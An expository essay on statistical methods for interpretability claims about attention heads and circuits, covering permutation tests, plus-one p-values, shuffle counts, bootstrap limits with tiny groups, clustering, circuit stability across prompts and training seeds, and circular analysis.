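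Removing the 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy on maths problems from 64.1% to 27.7%, while removing the controls reduced it to 37.3% (p = 0.02). When 256 heads were removed instead, accuracy was 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the controls, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

The shared heads probably make the difference at 512 look smaller than it is, since ablating the same head in both conditions can't create a difference. The larger problem is that the controls in the crowded layers are now the heads least like receivers instead of a random sample. The comparison there is between two extremes, and each of those layers has only one possible control set. The p-value also comes from a test across 32 problems, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of control heads.

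A researcher in this position could use a smaller group, take controls from neighbouring layers, or accept some overlap and report how much there is. The exact enrichment calculation avoids the problem because its pool includes the group. But it becomes uninformative when the group takes up most of a layer, because nearly every redraw then returns mostly the same heads.

### Matched sets can differ widely

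Random sets can give very different results even when they have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected group. *Inherited Heads* drew five such sets of 29 heads on Ultravox, and their steering accuracies were 0.8%, 15.8%, 32.5%, 38.3% and 65.0%. The selected heads reached 38.3%, which would have looked impressive against the 0.8% set alone and worse than random against the 65.0% set alone. On Qwen2-Audio, the accuracies of five random sets of 34 heads were all between 13.3% and 15.8%.

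*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found a similar contrast when it repeated a layer-matched ablation with eight more random draws. The results hardly varied on OLMo 1B, but on Pythia 1B they depended mainly on which heads were drawn. According to the preprint, a single draw is adequate when the effect of random ablation is small and one-sided, but it takes several draws to find out whether a model behaves like OLMo or like Pythia. A permutation test needs many more.

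### Competitive and self-contained null hypotheses

All the tests so far compare the group with other heads. Biologists also use tests that don't. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two null hypotheses about a set of genes that might differ in activity between, say, patients and healthy people:

- The *competitive* null hypothesis is that genes in the set differ no more often than genes outside it.
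- The *self-contained* null hypothesis is that no gene in the set differs at all.

The hypergeometric test is competitive, so its result depends on which heads the group is compared with. *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms* describes a simple self-contained test, which counts the positive genes in the set and compares that count with the number expected at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 5%.

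Suppose that noise gives a non-copying head a 5% chance of getting the copying label, independently of other heads. If none of the five heads in the invented group really copied, the probability that three or more would get the label is 0.0012. Three or more labels are therefore good evidence that the group contains at least one real copying head. They aren't evidence of enrichment, because the calculation ignores the other 139 heads, and the group would pass this test just as easily if every head in the network copied.

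Self-contained tests usually have more power because their null hypothesis is stricter. Goeman and Bühlmann recommend them for gene sets, but concede that almost every set may be significant when many genes differ. A self-contained test can't support the claim that a group has a property *more often* than other heads, which is a competitive claim.

Goeman and Bühlmann's other objection applies more directly to attention heads. The hypergeometric test assumes that genes are independent, but related genes tend to be correlated. They simulated data in which no gene truly differed and tested sets of 100 genes at the 5% level. With uncorrelated genes, 3.2% of sets were significant, compared with 12% when genes in the same set had a correlation of 0.5. At the 0.1% level, the same correlation produced false positives 4.9% of the time.

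Heads can be related too, for instance by sharing a key-value group. If the selection method tends to return similar heads, both 0.014 and 0.33 could be too small. Layer matching corrects only for similarity that comes from being in the same layer.

Goeman and Bühlmann also stress that a biologist would repeat the experiment with new people, not new genes, so a p-value based on redrawing genes doesn't indicate whether the result would hold for new people. This is less of a problem for a claim about one network, whose heads can all be examined. For a claim about transformers in general, the researcher would need several networks and would have to treat each network, not each head, as one observation.

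## How does a permutation test work, and how many shuffles does it need?

The p-values of 0.014 and 0.33 could be calculated with a formula that counts sets of heads because the statistic is a simple count. A permutation test estimates this kind of probability by shuffling the labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data are at least as extreme as the real data. It works with almost any statistic, provided the researcher can say which shuffles the null hypothesis allows.

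### The procedure

1. Choose a statistic, such as the number of copying heads in the group, and compute it for the real data.
2. Shuffle the labels among the heads in a way that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true.
3. Recompute the statistic with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are R shuffled values.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1) / (R + 1).

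In the worked example, a free shuffle randomly assigns the 18 copying labels among all 144 heads, while the group keeps the same five heads. The number of copying labels in the group then follows the hypergeometric distribution, so the p-value approaches about 0.014 as the number of shuffles grows. Shuffling labels only within each layer preserves the number of copying heads in every layer, and the p-value then approaches about 0.33, the layer-matched result.

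For a yes-or-no label, a formula gives the exact p-value, while shuffling is slower and only approximates it. Shuffling is more useful with graded scores. Suppose the group's three copying heads had the three highest copying scores in the network. The count would still be three and its p-value still 0.014, but only about one random group in 49,000 would contain all of the top three. A permutation test on the group's mean score would take into account how high the scores are, and it wouldn't need a cut-off for what counts as a copying head.

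Shuffling also works when restrictions are hard to build into a formula, or when there is no formula for how the statistic varies by chance, as with a model's accuracy after ablation. The researcher should choose the statistic before seeing the results. If she tries several and keeps the one with the smallest p-value, that p-value will tend to be too small.

### Why the p-value is never zero

The "+ 1" in the formula comes from treating the real labelling as one more shuffle. If the null hypothesis is true, the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the R + 1 values, so the chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is (b + 1) / (R + 1). Ties only make the test stricter, because step 5 counts them against the real value. If no shuffled value reaches the real one, the p-value is 1 / (R + 1).

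Using b / R, the share of shuffles that reach the real value, can wrongly give a p-value of zero. With 19 shuffles and no ties, the real statistic is the largest in one out of 20 tests of a true null hypothesis, so b / R gives a p-value of zero for something that happens 5% of the time. More shuffles can't justify a zero, because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements. In the layer-matched test, the p-value can't be lower than 1/14,520.

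*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) reports that genomics papers often understate permutation p-values by about 1/m, where m is the number of permutations. This error is harmless when the p-value is 0.3, but it matters when a researcher runs thousands of tests and looks for the smallest p-values, because an understated p-value can be zero, which remains significant after any correction for the number of tests.

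The same practice appears in interpretability. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses b / R in one of its tests and reports a p-value of 0.000 for one circuit. That could be a small number rounded down, but the paper's formula gives exactly zero whenever no shuffled value exceeds the real one.

The plus-one formula slightly overestimates the p-value on average. If the true p-value is p, the formula's average result is p + (1 − p)/(R + 1). Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) defends this bias because it forces researchers to run more shuffles before they can report a very small p-value. The post also relays an objection from the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso that if the null hypothesis is false, the real statistic doesn't come from the same distribution as the shuffled ones, so it shouldn't be pooled with them. They are right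 that the distributions differ in that case, but a p-value is a probability under the null hypothesis, where the pooling is correct. If the null hypothesis is false, pooling only makes the p-value a little too large, and more shuffles reduce the excess.

### How many shuffles are enough?

Two researchers who shuffle the same data will get slightly different p-values. This Monte Carlo error has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/R). For the worked example, where the exact p-value is 0.0142, the results would be:

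| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value | Average reported p-value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.0152 | 0.0037 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.0143 | 0.0012 |

With 19 shuffles, the result is significant at the 5% level only if none of the shuffled groups contains three or more copying heads. About a quarter of such tests would, by chance, miss a result whose exact p-value is 0.014.

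It takes roughly 100/p shuffles, or about 7,000 here, to bring the standard deviation down to a tenth of the p-value. *Test by permutation*, part of a PRIMER-e guide to statistical software, notes that a random subset of the possible permutations still gives an exact test, and that p-values from separate runs of 9,999 permutations differ in about the third decimal place. If the p-value is close to the threshold, the researcher should add shuffles to the existing ones rather than start again in the hope of a better result.

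Fewer shuffles can be enough when the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used 500 permutations and a threshold of 0.01 to decide whether a token's attention to an instruction at the start of the prompt was unusually high. With the plus-one formula, a token passes if at most four of the 500 shuffled values are at least as high as the real one. When the true p-value is 0.01, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.004, so many borderline results would change in a repeat run. But the paper averages the results over many heads and prompts, which reduces this noise considerably. I wouldn't rest a claim about one group of heads on 500 shuffles if the p-value was anywhere near the threshold.

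When there are few possible arrangements, it's better to enumerate them all. The count then includes the real arrangement, so the calculation needs no plus-one, and there is no Monte Carlo error. A computer can go through the 14,520 layer-matched sets almost instantly if the statistic is a count or a mean score, but 14,520 ablation experiments on a large model could take far too long. Many ordinary datasets have too many arrangements to enumerate. *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values* gives the example of two classes of 50 samples, which have about 10²⁹ arrangements.

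Extra shuffles can't make up for having too few possible arrangements. If the group is one head in a layer of 12, the within-layer test has only 12 arrangements and can't give a p-value below 1/12 = 0.083. Ten thousand shuffles would repeat the same 12. Repeats also make the plus-one formula slightly too strict. *permp*, Phipson and Smyth's function for the statistics language R, corrects for this by using the total number of possible permutations.

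### When heads can't swap labels freely

If a shuffle swaps labels between heads that aren't exchangeable, the p-value will be wrong no matter how many shuffles the researcher runs. The most familiar cause is a trend across layers, and the usual fix is to shuffle labels only within each layer.

Correlated heads are also a problem if the method tends to select them together. Correlation among the labels alone is not a problem, because the number of heads with the property in a completely random group follows the hypergeometric distribution regardless of which heads have it.

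Suppose a layer of 12 heads has four key-value groups of three. Only the three heads in one group copy, and the researcher's method returns exactly those three. If she shuffles the 12 labels freely, the chance of this result is 1 in 220, or 0.0045. But if heads with shared weights always behave alike and the method always selects them together, she has one observation, not three. She should then shuffle whole key-value groups as blocks, which gives a p-value of 1/4. Block shuffling can only swap blocks of the same size, and it often leaves too few arrangements for a small p-value.

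In other fields, the units often have neighbours. In *Central Dogma Transformer II*, a single-author preprint, Ota (2026) trained a transformer to predict how gene activity changes when researchers interfere with a stretch of DNA. The model's attention covers 896 adjacent segments of DNA. For each of five genes, Ota took the 10% of segments with the most attention and tested whether they overlapped with known regulatory elements more than expected by chance. Of 24 such tests, 23 had a Fisher p-value below 0.001.

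Fisher's test treats the segments as interchangeable, but neighbouring segments tend to be alike in both attention and function. If a run of ten high-attention segments falls on a long regulatory element, the ten matches are closer to one coincidence than to ten. Ota therefore added 1,000 circular permutations, each of which slides the whole attention profile along the DNA by a random distance and wraps the end round to the beginning. This keeps runs of similar segments together. He reports that the enrichment persisted under this test.

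For any one gene, though, the profile has only 896 distinct positions, so the circular test can't give a p-value below 1/896, or about 0.0011, and 1,000 random shifts must include repeats. Circular shifts also assume that every position along the DNA is equivalent, but Ota's windows are centred on the site of the interference. If attention and regulatory elements are both concentrated near the centre, sliding the profile breaks that alignment, which alone can make the enrichment look significant.

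In a second analysis of 28 genes, Ota drew segments freely instead of shifting the profile. The average enrichment for one type of regulatory site was 7.67, compared with 1.00 ± 0.27 for the random draws. Free draws break up the runs, so 0.27 is probably too low an estimate of how much the average could vary by chance. The gap is so large that correcting for runs would be unlikely to remove it. Free draws don't fix the centring problem either.

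Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem on a curved surface. In a spin test, they project a map of the brain's outer layer onto a sphere, rotate it at random, and measure how well it matches a second, unrotated map. The rotation keeps neighbouring regions together, as a circular shift does.

Neither method transfers well to attention heads. Head 3 in a layer is no closer to head 4 than to head 9, so apart from key-value groups there are no neighbours to keep together. Layers do have an order, so a researcher could slide the whole group up or down the network, but a 12-layer network allows only 12 positions. Sliding also treats early and late layers as equivalent, an assumption layer matching was meant to avoid.

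### Random head sets as a permutation test

Comparing a group of heads with random sets of heads is a permutation test, and each random set is one shuffle of group membership. The statistic can be anything measurable on a set of heads, including the damage from ablating it.

Many papers use only one random set, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Kadir and Sonntag show how much the result can depend on that one draw. They examined two earlier methods for finding heads that look at the relevant part of an image, both of which had been tested against a single random set when published.

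Kadir and Sonntag got their 12 sets of 100 heads from 12 settings, which combined the choices behind the two methods. They varied the question (which picked out part of the image by position or by description), the images (comics or photographs), and the tokens whose attention they measured (the last token of the prompt, the question or the generated answer). Sets from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, but sets that differed in which tokens were measured shared a median of 49.

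Their steering test used a grid of four pictures. They forced a set of heads to attend to the picture with the correct answer, then to a wrong one, and took the difference in the model's probability of the correct answer. The 12 discovered sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17. The 240 layer-matched random sets, 20 per setting, scored between −0.34 and +0.84.

Two of the 20 random sets did at least as well as even the discovered set that ranked highest against its controls, so its p-value was 3/21 = 0.14. The overly strong steering may partly explain the lack of significant results. In a pilot with much weaker steering, two of the discovered sets scored 0.87 and 0.79, while none of their random sets exceeded 0.35. Those scores look promising, but each set had only five controls, so its p-value can't be below 1/6.

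The necessity test, which blocked each set's attention to the image, gave clearer results. Seven of the 12 discovered sets did more damage when blocked than all 20 of their layer-matched controls, which gives each a p-value of 1/21 = 0.048. But Kadir and Sonntag ran 12 tests, and the Holm correction for multiple testing multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 controls, the lowest possible corrected p-value was 12/21 = 0.57, so no set could have been significant after correction, however large its effect.

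A set that beats all R controls has a corrected p-value of 12/(R + 1), which is exactly 0.05 with 239 controls and falls below 0.05 with 240 or more. Kadir and Sonntag therefore ran 250 controls for two settings that both used questions by description and measured attention from the question's tokens. Both discovered sets beat all 250, for a corrected p-value of 12/251 = 0.048. If one control had matched one of the sets, that set's p-value would have been 2/251, or 0.096 after multiplying by 12.

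The evidence for these two sets is much stronger than a p-value of 0.048 suggests. Their effects, 0.116 and 0.126, were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. A rank-based p-value doesn't reflect the size of this gap because it depends only on how many controls did at least as well. The other five sets that beat all 20 controls could not have passed the correction, so their failure isn't evidence against them.

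A small p-value can also come with a trivial effect. In another version of the necessity test, with 100 controls per set, two discovered sets had effects of only 0.004 and 0.001 but still beat every control, because the random sets varied so little. Their p-value was 0.0099, the same as for eight other sets with effects between 0.18 and 0.38.

The plus-one formula is also only approximate in this study. Its derivation requires the discovered set and the controls to be exchangeable, but the controls exclude the discovered heads, so they can overlap with one another but not with the discovered set. Each discovered set contains about 9% of the model's heads, so the distortion is probably small, though it could be larger in layers that contain many of the discovered heads.

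### Random circuits as a reference distribution

Shi and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole circuits in 2024. They tested six published circuits, two built into small networks and four discovered in trained ones. For comparison, they generated random circuits by adding random paths from the network's input to its output until each circuit had enough connections.

In one test, Shi and colleagues examined faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's performance. Their null hypothesis was that the published circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. They drew 100 random circuits and applied a binomial test. To reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, the published circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

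The plus-one formula gives the same cut-off, since 5/101 is just under 0.05, but the two tests support different claims. Suppose a circuit beats 9,200 of 10,000 random ones. It easily passes the binomial test, because it is almost certainly better than 90% of random circuits. Its permutation p-value is about 0.08, because 8% of random circuits do at least as well. Passing the binomial test therefore doesn't mean a circuit this good would rarely arise by chance. The random circuits may also differ from the published ones in shape, which could affect their faithfulness regardless of which connections they contain.

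The published circuits did well on this test. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections. The other two discovered circuits, which repeat earlier sequences and complete Python documentation, outperformed random circuits 30% of the model's size.

Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each discovered circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. For the Python circuit, the difference was no longer significant when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model. This is a tougher comparison because the random circuits can include some of the discovered circuit's own connections.

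The size of the damage was hard to interpret. When Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activity with activity from an altered prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the indirect-object or year-comparison circuit. This didn't happen when they set the activity to zero. They concluded that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit, even with random circuits for comparison.

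## What can a bootstrap show when there are only a few heads?

Researchers often use a bootstrap to see how precise an estimate from five heads is of the rate at which a method picks copying heads, which a permutation test doesn't show. They resample the observed data many times and measure how much the estimate varies. Efron (1979) introduced the technique in *Bootstrap Methods*.

### Resampling the group

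For the invented group, the procedure is:

1. List the five labels: three "copying" and two "not copying".
2. Draw five labels from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
3. Compute the share of copying heads in this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the shares, which is the *percentile interval*.

Ideally we would collect many groups of five heads from the same source and see how much their rates differ. The bootstrap uses the observed heads as a substitute for the source, so it works only if those heads resemble the source.

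A permutation test uses similar code but simulates the null hypothesis, so its shuffled rates centre on the baseline of 12.5%. The bootstrap measures uncertainty around the estimate by drawing only from the group, so its rates centre on the observed 60%.

The fraction of bootstrap resamples in which the rate is no higher than the baseline is a very unreliable p-value when the group is small. If the group were a single copying head, every resample would consist of that head, and the fraction would be zero, whereas the exact p-value is 0.125.

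### Why it fails on five heads

Each label in a resample has a 60% chance of being "copying", so the number of copying heads follows a binomial distribution. A resample has a 1.0% chance of containing no copying heads, a 7.7% chance of containing one and a 7.8% chance of containing five. The 2.5th percentile is therefore one in five and the 97.5th is five in five, so the 95% interval runs from 20% to 100%.

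If all five heads copied, every bootstrap resample would contain only copying heads, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. Five heads are too few to justify that certainty. The Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 48% to 100%.

To see how often the bootstrap interval is right, suppose the method has no preference for copying heads, so its true rate is 12.5%:

| Copying heads in the group | Bootstrap 95% interval | Contains 12.5%? | Probability of this count |
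|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | no | 51.3% |
| 1 | 0% to 60% | yes | 36.6% |
| 2 | 0% to 80% | yes | 10.5% |
| 3 | 20% to 100% | no | 1.5% |
| 4 | 40% to 100% | no | 0.1% |
| 5 | 100% to 100% | no | 0.003% |

Only groups with one or two copying heads give an interval that contains the true rate. Their probabilities are 5 × 0.125 × 0.875⁴ = 0.366 and 10 × 0.125² × 0.875³ = 0.105, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 47% of the time. Coverage is 94% when the true rate is 50%, but only 40% when it is 90%.

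The Wald interval also had 47% coverage. It matches the bootstrap because, as Efron showed, the bootstrap's variance for yes-or-no data is p(1 − p)/n, which the Wald formula also uses. Extra resamples can't help, because they only approximate a binomial distribution that we already know exactly.

Small samples are less of a problem when the data are continuous measurements. Efron simulated samples of 13 normally distributed values and used the bootstrap to estimate the average error of the sample median. The true average error was 0.95, and the bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01 over 200 trials.

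### Do other versions of the bootstrap help?

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. With five yes-or-no labels, its limits are still multiples of 20%, and they depend on how the program handles ties, which are resamples with the same rate as the real group. Three of the five real heads are copying heads, and about 35% of resamples also contain exactly three. If the program counts only resamples below the observed rate when it estimates the bias, the interval is 0% to 80%. If it also counts half of the ties, the interval is 20% to 100%. The baseline rate is inside the first interval but outside the second. If all five heads were copying heads, every resample would have a rate of 100%, so BCa would have no variation to adjust.

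A smoothed bootstrap adds a little random noise to each resampled value. In Efron's simulations this made hardly any difference. It also makes no sense for labels, since a head is either labeled "copying" or not. A researcher could add noise to the copying scores and apply the threshold again, but the result would then depend on the amount of noise.

The Bayesian bootstrap gives the observed heads random weights instead of resampling them. Its interval for three copying heads out of five is 19% to 93%, which looks more reasonable. But if every head in the group copies, the weighted rate is 100% whatever the weights are. When the true rate is 12.5%, the interval again contains it 47% of the time.

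All these versions use only the labels in the group, so none can allow for a kind of head that the group happens to lack. A beta-binomial model can. It describes the unknown rate by a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0% to 100% with two parameters, a and b. After the researcher observes x copying heads in a group of n, the distribution for the rate becomes:

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

Setting a = b = 1 treats all rates as equally plausible in advance. Three out of five then gives a Beta(4, 3) posterior, with a 95% interval of 22% to 88%. Five out of five gives an interval of 54% to 99.6%. If the true rate is 12.5%, intervals built this way contain it 98% of the time.

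The starting distribution matters a lot with only five heads. Treating all rates as equally plausible gives the method an 87.5% chance of beating the baseline before any data is seen. A sceptic might instead start from Beta(1, 7), whose average equals the 12.5% baseline. The interval for three out of five is then 10% to 57%, which includes the baseline, and the probability that the method beats the baseline is 95% instead of 99.7%. Reporting both results would be sensible.

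The model also predicts what a second group of five would contain if the method's rate stayed the same. If all rates are treated as equally plausible before seeing the first group, there is an 18% chance that the second group would contain at most one copying head. A failed replication would therefore not be very surprising, even if the enrichment were real.

### What are the five heads a sample of?

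The intervals above all treat the five heads as a sample, but the researcher has labelled every head in the network. If her selection method is deterministic, running it again on the same data would return the same five heads. The statement "60% of the group copies, compared with 12.5% of all heads" then has no sampling error as a description of this network, so it needs no interval or p-value.

The p-value of 0.014 adds only evidence about the method, by comparing the group it picked with the other possible groups in this network. The bootstrap interval requires a larger assumption, that the five heads are like independent draws from all the heads the method would pick in similar networks. Data from a single network can't show how much similar networks differ.

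A researcher can resample several other units, and each choice gives an interval for a different kind of uncertainty:

| Unit resampled | What the interval reflects |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Different tokens, if tokens in the same text were independent |
| Prompts | Different prompts from the same source |
| Heads | Different heads picked by the same method |
| Layers | Different layers, each with all its heads |
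| Training runs | The same kind of network trained again |
| Models | Other models, if those studied are typical |

Prompts are usually the easiest to resample. Suppose the researcher computed the copying scores from 10,000 prompts. Each bootstrap sample of prompts changes the scores slightly, but if no score is near the threshold, no label changes. Every resample then contains three copying heads out of five, and the interval is 60% to 60%. This shows that other prompts of the same kind would give the same labels, but it provides no information about other heads or other networks.

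### When observations come in clusters

Resampling tokens gives an even more misleading interval, because tokens from the same text are not independent. For example, a simple classifier given a small reasoning model's activity at a single token can identify which of 50 responses the token came from more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A different classifier was right 65% of the time. A classifier trained to predict from the activity at a token whether the final answer is correct could therefore do well just by recognising responses it had already seen.

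By a standard formula, N observations in clusters of m, with a correlation of r between observations in the same cluster, estimate an average about as precisely as N / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent observations. With 50 responses of 200 tokens each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. An interval that treats the tokens as independent would be about 4.6 times too narrow.

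The simplest remedy is to average within each response and analyse the 50 averages. A *cluster bootstrap* does much the same by resampling whole responses with all their tokens. When testing a classifier, the researcher should keep all tokens from each response together in either the training set or the test set.

Heads in the same layer can be related, so the code for *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) can run a layer-cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole layers. But the paper's comparison of nine models, with 5,408 heads in total, reports only point estimates, so it doesn't show what difference the clustering makes.

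A layer-cluster bootstrap needs many layers, but the invented group has heads in only two. Suppose two of its three heads in layer 5 copy and one of its two heads in layer 6 does. A resample can contain layer 5 twice, each layer once, or layer 6 twice, so the only possible copying rates are 67%, 60% and 50%. The resulting interval is 50% to 67%. Allowing for dependence should have made it wider than the 20% to 100% interval from resampling heads, but it is much narrower.

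### How much do circuits change when the prompts change?

So far, the group has stayed the same in every resample of prompts. But if the researcher selected the group using prompts, different prompts could have produced a different group. To include this uncertainty, she has to repeat the selection on each resampled dataset.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) resampled prompts to create 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the full circuit search on each. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects and comparing years. They also tried newly generated datasets and, for every task except agreement, paraphrased prompts.

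| How the prompts varied | Average Jaccard index between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The Jaccard index here compares sets of connections between components rather than sets of heads. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means each shares about 72% of its connections with the other. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

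The bootstrap is supposed to imitate collecting new data, but its 0.561 is below the 0.790 for newly generated datasets. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections change with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. Another possible reason for the gap is that a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, many of them repeated. The search therefore has less varied data, and the bootstrap could exaggerate how much a circuit would change with new prompts.

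Part of the instability comes from the connections' importance scores. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Estimates from a faster approximation often varied by more than their average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a small change in score can still move a borderline connection across the cut-off.

The search settings can matter more than the prompts. For year comparison in the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the search combined scores and replaced activity produced two circuits, one with 10 connections and one with 28. They shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet both had an error of about 20%.

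Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that the index weights all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core inside a changing circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such a core. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five Pythia models, using common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures of the two. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on tokens of any frequency. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared across most frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so different circuits don't necessarily use different mechanisms.

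That finding is less reassuring for an enrichment claim, which depends on which heads are in the group. If two searches return equally good circuits, one might have three copying heads out of five and the other only one. The mechanism could be stable even if the enrichment isn't, so the researcher should report how the number of copying heads varies when she repeats the selection.

### Training the network again

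Networks with the same design and training data can still differ, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in a random order. A number called the random seed sets these choices. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. To make claims about the procedure testable, they trained BERT from scratch 25 times, each with a different seed.

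They also developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and test examples together. Their main example is gender bias in how models match pronouns to occupations such as "doctor" and "nurse". They measured the correlation between a model's bias for each of 60 occupations and the real gender balance in those jobs. In the original models, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a researcher with only one of these models could have found either a weak or a strong correlation.

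Sellam and colleagues then compared two ways of reducing the bias with text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Training existing models further on this text gave an average correlation of 0.256, and training new models on it from the beginning gave 0.192. The p-value for the difference depended on what they resampled:

- seeds only: 0.005
- occupations only: 0.053
- both: 0.132

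Resampling only seeds treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, which makes the difference look well established. The difference is no longer significant once the test allows for uncertainty from both seeds and occupations.

Researchers can now do similar work on newer designs. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, which gives ten seeds at each of five sizes.

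Attention heads can differ considerably between training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times and those the size of GPT-2 small five times. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5. Even 0.70 may overstate the similarity, because the score uses only each head's best match.

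In the designs with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The invented group's layers 5 and 6 fall in this range. Training with AdamW, which handles weight decay differently from standard Adam, made heads in the deeper designs noticeably more stable with almost no change in performance. Seed stability therefore depends partly on the training method.

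*Spectral Probe-Circuits* found even larger differences between six runs of one small model. In one run, its method selected four heads in layer 0, but in the other five it selected heads only from layers 5 to 7. In one of those five runs, ablating its own selected heads reduced the task score from 0.526 to 0.273, while ablating the four layer 0 heads instead reduced it to 0.251. The layer 0 heads evidently mattered in both runs, although the method selected them in only one.

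Heads can also change roles during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. The 1-billion-parameter model was 99.0% accurate after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% accurate at the end. Two heads controlled the behaviour early in training, but a different head controlled it later. A group selected from an early checkpoint may therefore no longer control the behaviour in the finished model, even if the behaviour itself has hardly changed.

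An enrichment claim can still hold, because it doesn't require the same heads to appear in every run. The researcher can apply her method to each network separately and compare each resulting group with layer-matched sets from the same network. Suppose she did this for ten runs and each gave the same result as the invented network. The groups would contain 30 copying heads in total, compared with an average of 20.8 for layer-matched sets. The combined p-value would be about 0.004, although each run alone gives 0.33.

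That p-value applies only to those ten networks. For a claim about future runs, each run counts as one observation, and a bootstrap over a handful of runs again tends to give too narrow an interval. Basavaraj and Kumar trained a small model with eight seeds, with and without a change that removes part of each head's output. The change reduced the model's prediction loss by an average of 0.0029, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.0017 to 0.0040. The standard t interval, calculated from their reported mean and standard deviation, is about 30% wider, at 0.0014 to 0.0044. Both intervals exclude zero, but a smaller effect might not pass both tests. With eight normally distributed differences, a nominal 95% percentile bootstrap interval contains the true average only about 89% of the time.

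## What if the heads were chosen by the score that is then tested?

The researcher in the worked example picked her five heads without using the copying score. Suppose she had picked the five heads with the highest copying scores. The 18 copying heads are by definition the 18 highest scorers, so all five would be copying heads, and the hypergeometric test would give a p-value of 0.00002. She would get the same p-value in any network with 18 copying heads out of 144, even if the scores were random numbers.

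This is a *circular analysis*, which means selecting and testing heads with the same data or with dependent scores. The p-value is meaningless because it is calculated as if any five heads could have formed the group, but her method could select only the five with the highest scores.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists publicly confronted this problem in 2009. A brain scan divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels, so researchers usually select some of them for closer study. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select voxels and to analyse them. Reusing the data this way is safe only if the test statistic is independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis.

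Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least one analysis was circular in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. The distortion may often be small or irrelevant to the main claim, so they didn't conclude that all these papers were wrong.

The bias from selecting and testing on the same data can be very large. In one experiment, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on half the scanning runs and testing it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy, but it did about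 as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original analysis had therefore produced a false finding that looked as convincing as the real one.

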